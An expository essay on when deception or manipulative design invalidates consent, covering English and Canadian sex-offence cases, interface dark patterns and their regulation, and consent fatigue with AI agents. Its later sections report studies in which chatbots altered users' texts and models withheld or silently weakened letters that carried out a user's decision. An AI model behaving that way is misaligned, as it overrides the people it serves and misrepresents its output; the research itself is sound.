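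One federal appeals court holds that police seeking consent to a search may pose as civilians, but may not identify themselves as officers and then lie about why they want to come in. Posing as a civilian conceals more, but lying as a known officer exploits people's trust in the police.

In medicine, American courts treat an operation as battery if the doctor obtained the patient's agreement by fraud. A doctor who merely fails to mention a risk usually faces a negligence claim instead, and the patient must show harm. The Supreme Court of California said in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972) that battery should be reserved for operations to which the patient had not consented. Medical law draws a similar line, but an outright lie about a reason for agreeing can still make the operation a battery.

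### The English line on sexual offenses

By 1888, courts in England and Ireland had recognized two kinds of lie that remove consent to sex: impersonating a woman's husband and presenting sex as medical treatment. In *R v Clarence*, decided that year, a husband had not told his wife that he had a venereal disease, and the court held that he had committed no offense under the statute on violence against the person. Justice Stephen explained that in the recognized cases "the act consented to is not the act done". Justice Wills thought it would be hard to know where to stop if other lies counted, since bigamists and seducers also deceive.

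A century later, in *R v Linekar* (1995), a man had agreed to pay a sex worker but never intended to. The Court of Appeal held that this was not rape, and limited the relevant lies to the same two categories. Parliament wrote versions of them into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A court must find that there was no consent if the defendant intentionally deceived the complainant about the "nature or purpose" of the act, or obtained consent by impersonating someone the complainant knew personally. Under the general definition in section 74, people consent if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Later argument has mostly been about which other lies take away that freedom.

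| Case | What the complainant allegedly did not know | Could it remove consent under section 74? |
|---|---|---|
| *R v B* (2006) | The man had HIV | No |
| *Assange* (2011) | The man was not using a condom, which was her condition | Yes |
| *F* (2013) | The man did not intend to withdraw, which was her condition | Yes |
| *McNally* (2013) | The defendant's gender | Yes |
| *Monica* (2018) | The man was an undercover police officer | No |

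*Assange* was about extradition, and the court considered only whether the alleged conduct would be an offense in England. *F* and *Monica* were challenges to decisions not to prosecute. None of the three cases established that anyone had committed a crime.

The complainant in *Monica* was an environmental activist whose partner had been sent to infiltrate her group. Her argument resembled that of Ana Margarita Martinez, who unknowingly married a Cuban spy, but the English court rejected it. The court found that judges in earlier cases had treated lies as destroying consent only if they were closely connected to the performance of the sexual act or so fundamental that they amounted to impersonation.

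In *R v Lawrance* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this test to a man who had told a woman that he'd had a vasectomy. She asked again before they had sex, he reassured her, and she agreed to sex without a condom. The next morning he wrote to her that he was still fertile. She became pregnant and had a termination. A jury convicted him on two counts of rape, but the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions.

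The judges accepted that she would have refused but for the lie. But they held that this "but for" test is not enough, because it would also cover lies about marriage, wealth, politics or religion, and would make a bigamist guilty of raping the second spouse. In *Assange* and *F*, the women had put physical limits on what they agreed to, whereas the woman in *Lawrance* had agreed to everything that physically happened, and the lie concerned its risks and consequences. The court added that it makes no difference whether the defendant lies or fails to disclose something.

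The trial judge had called this distinction "artificial", since people use condoms, withdrawal and vasectomies mainly to prevent pregnancy. A purely physical test would at least be predictable, but *McNally* does not fit it. The court there accepted that the acts were physically the same whatever the defendant's gender, but said that their sexual nature was different as a matter of common sense.

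In *R v BVA* (2025), the Court of Appeal stretched the test further. A man had filmed himself sexually touching a woman who was apparently asleep. At trial, she accepted that she might have agreed to the touching, but said she would never have agreed to the filming, which she learned about from the police almost five years later. The court upheld his conviction for sexual assault because the filming was closely enough connected to the touching for his silence about it to remove her consent. He had held the phone in one hand and touched her with the other, the filming started and stopped with the touching, and making the video was a central purpose of what he did.

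The result is easy to sympathize with, but it fits awkwardly with *Lawrance*. The court reasoned partly that filming turned a passing act into a permanent record, but a lasting record is a consequence of the encounter, much as a pregnancy is. The court also said that filming might sometimes be only a background circumstance. A camera hidden on a shelf might be one example, although the person filmed would probably object just as strongly.

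The LCCSA (2026), an English association of criminal defense solicitors, lists *BVA* under filming and consent in its May 2026 update. Any broader rule may have to come from Parliament. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, saw reason to treat lies about HIV as destroying consent, but in 2000 it left the matter to experts in public health and social policy. In *Lawrance*, the judges repeated that these questions need public debate.

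### Canada's two routes

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Kirkpatrick* (2022) concerned a woman who had agreed to sex only with a condom. Ross Kirkpatrick wore one the first time that night but not the second, and she realized this only afterward. The trial judge dismissed the charge, reasoning that she had agreed to intercourse and that there was no evidence of fraud. The Supreme Court upheld the order for a new trial.

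All nine judges agreed on that result, but York University's *No Still Means No* explains that they split five to four on the reason. The majority held that sex with a condom and sex without one are different acts, and that the woman had agreed only to the first. Justice Martin wrote that "no, not without a condom" cannot mean "yes, without a condom". The minority reasoned that she had agreed to the act, but that her consent could be ineffective if she had been deceived.

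On the majority's approach, prosecutors don't have to prove fraud, because there was no consent in the first place. But the court kept an earlier decision, *Hutchinson* (2014), for condoms that someone has secretly pierced. In those cases, the complainant has consented to the act, but fraud invalidates the consent. It seems odd that sabotaging a condom and not wearing one should be wrong for different legal reasons, when the complainant wanted the same protection in both cases. Still, having both routes lets a Canadian court consider fraud even after it finds that the complainant agreed to the physical act, whereas in *Lawrance* that finding largely decided the case.

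### Rubenfeld's riddle

American criminal law almost universally rejects the claim that sex obtained by fraud is rape. Rubenfeld asks why, because the claim seems to follow from two legal positions: many courts and statutes define rape as sex without consent, and American courts have said elsewhere for more than a century that consent obtained by fraud is "no consent at all".

Sommers describes Mischele Lewis, a New Jersey nurse who discovered that her fiancé had lied about his name, his profession and why he needed to borrow money. He was a con artist who had been in prison for bigamy. New Jersey did not treat what he had done as sexual assault, and her case led a state lawmaker to propose a new offense of "sexual assault by fraud". By the count Sommers cites, only seven states treat fraud as always invalidating consent to sex.

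The usual legal explanation for why sex obtained by lying isn't rape is that rape requires force, and deception isn't force. But most scholars of rape law want to abolish or change the force requirement, because it doesn't protect people who submit under other kinds of pressure. If consent becomes the only test, these scholars will have to explain why lies don't invalidate it.

Rubenfeld's solution is to drop the idea that rape law protects sexual autonomy, a person's right to decide with whom and under what circumstances to have sex. He argues instead that rape violates a right to *self-possession*, meaning physical control over one's own body, which slavery and torture also violate. On this view, someone deceived into sex keeps that control. He admits that this makes the requirement of force seem more defensible than its critics think.

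In *No Way Around Consent*, Dougherty (2013) replies that Rubenfeld's theory still depends on consent. Some people willingly let a partner tie them up, and Rubenfeld must say that they have consented to losing control. Suppose Smith obtains that consent from Jones by falsely claiming to have gone to Yale. By Rubenfeld's own reasoning about fraud, the consent is invalid. The encounter would then become rape when Smith ties the rope, though the lie was the same throughout.

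Dougherty also argues that the theory excuses too much. Daniel Boro posed as a doctor and persuaded women that they had a fatal disease, which they could cure by having sex with a man injected with a serum, who was in fact Boro. Raymond Mitchell impersonated women's partners on the telephone and persuaded them to wait for him blindfolded. The women in both cases kept physical control of their bodies, so self-possession does not explain what was wrong.

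Dougherty therefore reluctantly accepts the riddle's conclusion that lies about deal-breakers, even the one about Yale, invalidate consent to sex. Dougherty shares Rubenfeld's feeling that such lies are not that bad, and suggests a lesser offense than rape. Makeup would count only if it changed the other person's decision, and Dougherty distinguishes keeping something private from deceiving. That distinction would not help a defendant in England, where *Lawrance* treats silence and lies alike. Dougherty also does not claim that the law should certainly punish these lies, because the offense might be hard to draft and prove.

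### What most people think

Sommers disputes one premise of the riddle, arguing that the rest of the law is less strict about fraud than Rubenfeld suggests, as the clinic and railroad cases show. Perhaps judges share a common intuition that deceived people still consent. To find out how common this intuition is, Sommers gave short stories to Americans recruited online.

The first study used nearly two dozen stories. In one, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, so Frank lies and says he is single. When 100 respondents rated her consent from 0 to 100, the average was 77. Thirty-two percent gave the maximum score and only 12 percent gave a score below the midpoint, though most thought Frank had behaved very badly. The results were similar when no sex was involved. In one such story, a surgeon falsely tells a patient that insurance will cover an ankle operation, and 66 percent of 97 respondents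 rated the patient's consent above the midpoint. Five of the stories showed the same pattern in a nationally representative sample of 231 people.

The second study tested whether people thought this "consent" made any moral difference. It compared deceiving someone with ignoring their refusal, using 101 respondents for a story about sex and 101 for one about surgery. Both groups rated the deceived person as having consented more than the person who had refused, and thought the deceiver deserved less punishment. But other results from the surgery story weaken its support for Sommers's view. The deceived patient's consent scored only 42 out of 100, and 60 percent of respondents said that as jurors they would find the surgeon liable for battery, which was not significantly different from the 69 percent when the patient had refused outright.

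In the third study, 111 people read about a man who either lies to a woman about being married or threatens to spread her embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. Another group had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. A further 151 people also judged sex less consensual when the man had got the woman very drunk than when he had lied to her, so respondents were not simply treating every yes as consent.

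One explanation is that a deceived person, unlike a threatened one, wants to go ahead at the time. The fourth study, with 152 people, counts against this. The woman willingly agreed in all three stories, but the average consent rating was 79 when the man lied about being married, 46 when he lied about having HIV, and 26 when he impersonated his twin brother.

The fifth study tested whether people's judgments about consent depended on how much a lie mattered to the person deceived or on whether it was about the act itself. A total of 604 people read its stories. One story was about Brett, who volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to be useful. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything. In the other, the professor says the exam will be of Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. Respondents understood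 that Brett cared more about the teaching, but they thought the lie about which body part would be examined did more damage to his consent.

Most people therefore seem to follow something like the old distinction between factum and inducement, though about an eighth to half of respondents disagreed, depending on the study. The distinction's popularity may explain why judges find it natural, but doesn't show that they are right. Sommers thinks the common view fails to protect autonomy because it uses convention to determine which facts matter to Brett.

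### Is the line principled?

The line makes sense in its central cases. Someone who disguises one act as another does something the other person never consented to, just as the surgeon did by operating on the wrong ear, so there is no need to ask whether the lie spoiled that person's consent.

But the idea of an act doesn't determine how finely we should describe it. A woman who says "not without a condom" has limited what she agrees to, and so has one who says "not with a married man". The Canadian majority could answer that a condom changes the physical act and the man's being married doesn't. That test is fairly clear, but it would exclude one of the two original examples, since a man who impersonates a woman's husband need not change the physical act either. English courts have avoided this result by also counting identity, purpose and, in *McNally*, gender, so they need some other reason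 to exclude lies about fertility or a false identity as a fellow activist.

That reason seems to be the seriousness of the offense. Rape carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment in England, and under a "but for" test juries would have to decide whether lies about love, money or politics had changed someone's mind. These are good reasons to keep many lies out of the law of rape, but not to think that the woman in *Lawrance* validly consented. A court could hold that the lie invalidated her consent and that the resulting wrong was not rape.

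The law treats fraud as a separate crime from taking property by force. In *R v B*, the Court of Appeal raised a similar possibility for sex, contrasting rape charges with "tailor-made charges of deception". Without a separate deception offense, a court that thinks a lie does not deserve a rape conviction has a strong incentive to say that the deceived person consented.

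## When does the law reject agreement obtained through a manipulative interface?

A company that tricks customers into clicking "accept" usually risks a fine, refunds or an order to change its website. Far less is at stake than in a rape trial, and lawmakers have been much more willing to reject the agreement or to punish whoever obtained it. Their usual target is the *dark pattern*, an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Four designs are especially common:

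- *A hidden refusal.* A website's cookie banner has a large "Accept all" button. A visitor who wants to refuse has to open "Manage options" and hunt for the switches.
- *A preselected box.* The box that agrees to marketing emails is already ticked, so anyone who ignores it has agreed.
- *Repeated asking.* An app asks to track the user's location, offers only "Yes" and "Not now", and asks again next week.
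- *A cancellation maze.* Joining takes one click, while leaving takes several pages of warnings and special offers.

All of these designs can work without a false statement. Philosophers struggle to define manipulation partly because it can be hidden, like a preselected box that users overlook, or obvious, like an app that keeps asking. On Mandava and Millum's view, the pestered user's consent would usually be valid, because they could have tapped "Not now" again, but some of the laws below are stricter.

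### How well the designs work

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran the best-known experiments in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. In a talk of the same name, Strahilevitz (2022) explained that the samples were large and weighted to match American adults who are online. Participants first answered questions about themselves, then saw an offer of identity-theft protection that was free for six months and billed monthly after that.

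One group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3 percent accepted. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which labeled acceptance as recommended and replaced "decline" with "other options", and 25.8 percent accepted. A third group saw an aggressive version, which also made people who tried to decline wait through screens about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question, and 41.9 percent accepted. Tripling the monthly fee, from $2.99 to $8.99, made no significant difference to the acceptance rate.

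Participants didn't know the service was fake and, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, believed their own money was at stake. Their choices are therefore better evidence than the hypothetical ones in the angioplasty experiment. *Dark Patterns* also notes that people who saw the mild version were less likely to get angry, so a company that wants signups without complaints has reason to prefer mild manipulation. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked especially well, while messages urging people to act immediately did not.

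*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 consent banners from popular British websites. It checked whether each banner required explicit consent, made refusing as easy as accepting, and left optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8 percent met all three conditions. In a field experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but the result agrees with the much larger American experiments.

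Other banner experiments found weaker effects, perhaps because people agree to cookies out of habit. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), first published in 2021, describes two experiments. In the first, with 228 people, most participants agreed to every request, with or without a dark pattern. The second, with 255 people, reversed the designs to favor refusal, and participants refused far more often when refusal was preselected or when agreeing took extra steps. A dark pattern can therefore look harmless in an experiment whose participants would have agreed anyway.

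*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much each button stands out on banners from real websites, without recording anyone's choice. This can show that a banner favors one answer, but not how many people it influences.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Matthew Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) told participants to choose the most private settings on a video-streaming site. Preselected options, obstacles and confusing wording still led many of them to give up data, even though they understood the goal. Repeated asking alone also got people to give up data. These designs therefore also work on people who are paying attention and trying to protect their privacy.

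### When a click is not consent

Under Article 4(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and that the company must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If a click does not meet these conditions, the company has no valid consent and may not use the data unless it has another legal ground.

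In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice applied these requirements to a German online lottery whose entry page had a preticked box agreeing to advertising cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent. It reasoned that nobody could objectively establish whether a user who left it ticked had meant to agree, since some might not have read the text or even seen the box.

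Some entrants probably read the text and were happy to accept the cookies. They may have come close to what Faden and Beauchamp call an autonomous authorization, but their agreement is invalid under the rules, like everyone else's. The court didn't have to identify these entrants.

California has a similar definition and adds that agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent. Colorado and Connecticut have the same rule. California defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, so a company can't defend a design just by saying it meant no harm. The state's regulations require symmetry, so the more private option may not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. One of their examples of a violation is a request whose only answers are "Yes" and "Ask me later", because it gives users no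 way to decline.

These rules have less effect in California than they would in Europe, because Californian businesses may sell most adults' data until the person objects. A business needs consent mainly when it wants to do more than the law already allows, such as selling the data of someone who has objected. It must wait at least twelve months after the objection before asking that person to reconsider.

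### When the design itself is unlawful

Other laws penalize the business without cancelling the user's agreement. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mentions giving one option more prominence, repeatedly asking about a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. Article 25 does not cancel an agreement obtained this way, so a platform could pay a fine while its users remained subscribed, unless another law released them.

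In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* explains that designs that manipulate without deceiving are harder to prosecute, although Strahilevitz thinks the ban on "unfair" practices gives regulators more leeway.

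Congress passed a more specific law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), in 2010. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) lists its three requirements for online sellers that keep charging customers until they object. The sellers must disclose the main terms before taking billing information, get express informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop it.

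Regulators have used these laws against some very large companies:

| Regulator | Company | Amount | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| French data protection authority, 2021 | Google | €150 million | Accepting cookies took one click and refusing took several |
| French data protection authority, 2021 | Facebook | €60 million | The same |
| French data protection authority, 2025 | Google | €325 million | Steered new account holders toward advertising cookies, and put ads among Gmail messages without consent |
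| French data protection authority, 2025 | Shein | €150 million | Placed cookies before visitors chose, and more after they refused |
| California privacy agency, 2025 | Honda | $632,500 | Demanded too much information from people exercising their rights, and made refusing cookies take more steps than accepting them |
| US Federal Trade Commission, 2025 | Amazon | $2.5 billion | Enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel |
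| European Commission, 2025 | X | €120 million | Sold "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully verifying buyers, among other breaches |

In the first two French cases, the authority reasoned that making refusal harder discourages people from refusing, so their agreement is not free. It did not need evidence of what any particular visitor wanted. Shein's conduct was simpler because its website placed cookies even after people clicked "refuse all". Like the doctor in the Ontario transfusion case, it ignored a refusal rather than manipulating the answer.

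The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon's checkout pages pushed shoppers toward a Prime subscription and made the option to decline hard to find, and that the cancellation process was hard to navigate. Amazon employees had named that process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Shortly before trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) by taking billing information before disclosing the subscription's terms. Amazon then settled, without admitting wrongdoing, for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the Iliad process was unlawful.

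### Two unfinished reforms

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. Rijo reports that the agency was then receiving nearly 70 complaints a day about subscriptions and similar charges, up from 42 in 2021. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped an economic analysis required for expensive rules.

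According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the decision brought back the FTC's original 1973 rule, which covers only plans where a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines. Record clubs worked this way. In *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission restarted the process in March 2026 by asking the public whether the old rule needs amending. Regulatory Oversight (2026) points out that the notice contains no draft text and asks whether a new rule is necessary at all. The FTC had not published a draft by early December 2026. ROSCA remains in force, and some local governments have gone further. TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026) reports that the city's rule took effect on October 1.

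The EU is considering a broader reform. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed replacing the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. If they adopt it as written, it would apply twelve months after entering into force.

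The Digital Fairness Act's general ban on manipulative interfaces borrows much of its wording from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would apply more broadly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 25 covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already covers. The new ban would apply to every business with an online interface, and the Commission could fine the most widespread violations up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

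The proposal also lists designs that are unfair in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Euronews count of ten entries, including preticked extras, false claims of low stock and nagging pop-ups. Free trials could no longer become paid subscriptions unless the customer actively accepted. In effect, this would apply the reasoning of *Planet49*, which concerned data, to payments. American law still lets a seller treat a customer's silence as agreement to the next payment if the seller disclosed the terms, got consent at the start and made it simple to stop.

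Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's power to add designs to the list without new legislation, but think the Commission should also be able to update the offline entries. They leave open how well the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents. Before the proposal came out, DSA Observatory (2026) argued that the law should cover every influence and interaction consumers encounter online, and should make exploiting a person's digital vulnerability a breach of a business's professional duties.

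### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can hide a refusal or keep asking without displaying any buttons. The EU's AI Act addresses some manipulation of this kind. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if all of the following are true:

- the technique aims at materially distorting people's behavior, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
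- it causes someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
- that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also applies only when the harm is significant. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

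A chatbot that manipulates a pensioner into handing over their savings would probably meet the harm condition. One that makes customers feel guilty until they agree to another month at $5 probably would not, even if it did this to a million people, unless regulators are allowed to add the small losses together. The condition makes sense for a ban with such heavy fines, but it is a poor test of whether someone consented, because it excludes the wrong that matters most in the opening example about surgery. If a hospital's chatbot manipulated a patient into agreeing to an operation that then went well, the patient might have a good claim that they never validly consented, but Article 5 would not apply because the decision harmed nobody.

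Esben Kran, Jord Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots do such things in *DarkBench*. They sent 660 prompts to 14 language models from five companies and had other models judge the replies. On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48 percent of the replies. The most common, at 79 percent, was *sneaking*, in which a model changes the meaning of a text that the user has asked it to rephrase. The overall figure is hard to interpret because the test also counts some behavior that has little to do with steering people's choices, such as producing harmful content. All the models are now out of date, and the study did not measure how the replies affected users.

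In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested newer models and studied people's reactions. In one test, six models each helped a founder plan to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models carried out this decision in only 9 of 90 replies. They withheld the email in 45 and wrote one that merely paused or delayed the plan in 36.

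Yang then gave 360 people a fictional investment to manage with an AI assistant's help. They all decided to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. When the assistant complied, 53 of 60 people sent the letter. For another 60, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without flagging the change. Forty-five of them sent it, and seven sent a cancellation. They rated their assistant no more likely to be trying to change their minds than the first group rated theirs. If people don't notice a dark pattern, regulators who rely on complaints may never hear about it.

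The researchers scripted the assistant's replies, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real assistants would do this. Many participants may also have changed their minds, since even in the group with the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 preferred suspension by the end. But 11 of the people who sent the suspension letter said afterward that they still wanted to cancel. They resemble the singer who signs a deed thinking it is an autograph. The law makes an exception for careless signers, and a company could argue that these people were careless because the whole letter was on their screens. That argument is weaker when the company sold them an assistant so that they wouldn't have to write and check every letter themselves.

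### Judging the design instead of the user

The French authority and the court in *Planet49* judged a design without asking what any one user was thinking. This is useful because nobody can tell which users accepted because of the design, perhaps not even the users themselves. By Luguri and Strahilevitz's numbers, about 11 of every 42 people who accepted the aggressive offer would have accepted a plain one, and the other 31 or so accepted because of the design. A court that decided each case separately would need to know how strongly each person objected, which is what Dougherty and Manson disagree about in cases of deception. Under a rule about designs, a regulator can check a banner once and decide for millions of visitors.

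But such a rule also rejects the agreement of the 11 who really wanted the service. This hardly matters for cookies, because the website can ask again with a fair banner. It would matter more if a subscriber lost a service they relied on. A fair design doesn't guarantee real consent either. Two equal buttons satisfy the symmetry rule even if the visitor has seen fifty banners that day and no longer reads them, a problem known as consent fatigue.

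Conversations are harder to judge because there is no single banner to inspect. The proposed Digital Fairness Act's general ban might well cover a sales chatbot, and a chatbot can make a false claim about low stock. But many of the clearest rules, such as those on preticked boxes and equal buttons, describe features of a screen. A chatbot's replies also depend on what the user has told it, so a tester who sends one standard message may see nothing wrong. In another of Yang's scenarios, an executive asked for a letter or announcement that went against what they had been saying about a former employee. Five models fulfilled all 130 of these requests when they received them without the earlier conversation. When the conversation was included, the six models withheld the document 73 times out of 270.

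Regulators could run many long test conversations, or randomly assign real users to the company's chatbot or a neutral one and compare how many agree. But an average can hide manipulation of a small group. Suppose the neutral chatbot gets 20 percent of users to agree. The company's chatbot behaves identically, except that it makes the one user in twenty who mentions being lonely feel guilty, and 60 percent of those users agree. The overall rate rises only from 20 to 22 percent, and by the usual statistical standards an experiment would need about 6,500 users in each group to detect the difference reliably. An experiment limited to lonely users would need far fewer, but regulators would first have to think of testing that group.

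An interface that greatly changes how many people agree may not be manipulative. If a bigger button gets more people to agree, that is a problem, because a button's size is no reason to agree. But a chatbot can change people's minds by telling them something true and relevant. In Yang's experiment, 88 percent of people sent the cancellation letter when the assistant simply complied, but only 61 percent did when it asked permission before giving its opinion. Judged by its effect alone, asking permission would look like a dark pattern.

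Someone would have to read the conversation to tell good advice from pressure. One way to arrange this, based on the GDPR's burden of proof, would be to require a company that relies on consent given in a chat to keep the transcript and be able to show that the consent was free and informed. But regulators would then have to judge users' conversations one at a time, which design rules were meant to make unnecessary.

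## Why do repeated permission requests stop producing meaningful consent?

*Consent fatigue* means that people pay less attention to requests for agreement as they receive more of them. It can happen even if nobody lies, hides a button or nags, so laws against manipulative design do little to prevent it. People who supervise AI agents now face the same problem, sometimes with much more at stake than when they accept website cookies.

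### Notice and choice

Cookie banners grew out of *notice-and-choice*, an approach to privacy law that American regulators adopted in the 1990s. It lets a company use people's data once the company has disclosed what it does with the data and they have agreed. In its weakest form, a company posts a privacy policy, and anyone who keeps using the website counts as having agreed. European law counts only a clear action as agreement, which is one reason Europeans see so many banners.

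In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated how long it would take people to read the privacy policy of every website they visit, as they are meant to. A popular website's policy took about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the average American internet user visited an estimated 1,462 sites a year. Reading each policy once would therefore take about 244 hours, or six full working weeks, not counting time spent rereading policies after companies change them.

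An AI system can now summarize a policy in seconds, but the user would still have 1,462 summaries a year to think about. At one minute each, that would take about 24 hours. Most of that time would be wasted, since most of the policies contain nothing the user would object to, and the banners don't show which ones do.

Careful reading also fails to protect people when the harm comes from combining data. Suppose a woman lets a supermarket record her purchases, a fitness app track her sleep and a map app store her location. Each company accurately discloses what it collects and that it may sell the records. A data broker buys all three sets and works out that she is pregnant before she has told anyone. None of the three companies could have warned her, because none knew what the others had. On DeGrazia and Millum's view, which mostly requires the person asking to disclose what they know, all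 three of her agreements could be valid, even though nobody asked her whether her records could be combined to infer her pregnancy, which she would have minded.

Many services also present their terms as take-it-or-leave-it. A parent who dislikes the data practices of their child's school app must either accept them or miss the school's messages. Most websites don't owe anyone an account, so refusing service to people who won't share data usually isn't a threat. The school is a harder case, because it arguably owes parents its messages whether or not they agree. Under the GDPR, making any service conditional on data use that the service doesn't need counts against the consent being freely given.

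The legal scholar Daniel Solove brought these problems together in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Some are cognitive, such as when people don't read policies or misjudge risks, and clearer notices might help. Others are structural and would remain even for a well-informed, rational person, because there are too many companies to keep track of and nobody can foresee what combined data will reveal. The dilemma is that the obvious alternative, letting the law decide which uses of data to allow, takes choices away from people who may want to make them.

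In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove no longer tries to make privacy consent genuine. Solove argues that it is mostly a fiction, in Europe as well as America, and that the law should treat it as something between consent and no consent. Borrowing Hurd's comparison, Solove calls it consent without the magic. A click would give a company only a weak and restricted permission to use data, and the company would owe the user four duties:

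- to ask for consent appropriately;
- to avoid thwarting the user's reasonable expectations;
- to be loyal to the user; and
- to avoid creating unreasonable risks.

This proposal protects users mainly through a company's duties to be loyal and careful. Those duties apply whatever the user clicks, which raises the question of what the click adds. It still lets people refuse a company, and treating a click as a refusal relies less on fiction than treating it as consent. Murky consent also resembles Renzo's defective consent, which permits an act but leaves the person who acts owing something.

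### Europe's attempt to ask less often

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to EU privacy and data law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission wanted its cookie changes to limit consent fatigue. The most ambitious change would require websites to honor an automatic signal from the visitor's browser. In principle, a person could refuse advertising cookies once in their browser settings and not see a banner about them again.

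In June 2026, the consumer organization BEUC told governments in *Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus* that the signal was one of the few parts of the package that would simplify anything for consumers. But *EU governments' talks on digital simplification rules fail to reach consensus* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reports that most governments wanted to delete it. The Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, removed the signal from its text on June 18. PPC Land reports that Google played a central role in the lobbying against it. The privacy group noyb complained that, without the signal, Europeans would still have to make billions of clicks a year.

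The EU Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the governments want fewer cookie banners, but not too few. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, lists the main changes to cookie rules. Websites would not need consent for six purposes, including counting their visitors and measuring ads that depend only on the page being viewed. After a refusal, a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again.

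As of early December 2026, none of this is law. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament has not adopted its own position and will probably do so in February 2027. Parliament could still put the signal back, and would then have to negotiate a final text with the Council.

The four-month wait would help people who keep returning to the same few sites. But someone who regularly visits 100 sites and always refuses could still see 300 banners a year, while someone who accepts may see far fewer. The exemptions would reduce the number of banners without making anyone's consent better informed, because the law, not the visitor, would give permission. That seems fine for counting visitors, since few people would object. The Council's text would also let companies train AI on personal data without asking, if they can show a legitimate interest, and many more people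 might object to that.

A browser signal is better suited to refusing than to agreeing. A user can clearly refuse advertising cookies from everyone, but agreeing to them from everyone would cover companies the user has never heard of, and it is hard to see how that could meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific and informed. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* that 19 groups asked in September for a signal that would be binding for each company and each purpose separately. That would make agreement more meaningful, but users who wanted to agree to anything would have to make many more choices.

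### When an AI agent asks

An AI *agent* carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending emails. Many agents ask the user for permission before doing anything risky. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, did this by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace the prompts with *auto mode*. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those it classifies as too dangerous.

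Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) partly attributes the change to how users responded to permission prompts. They approved 97 percent of the prompts, but when the agent instead presented a plan for the whole task, they rejected the plan 39 percent of the time.

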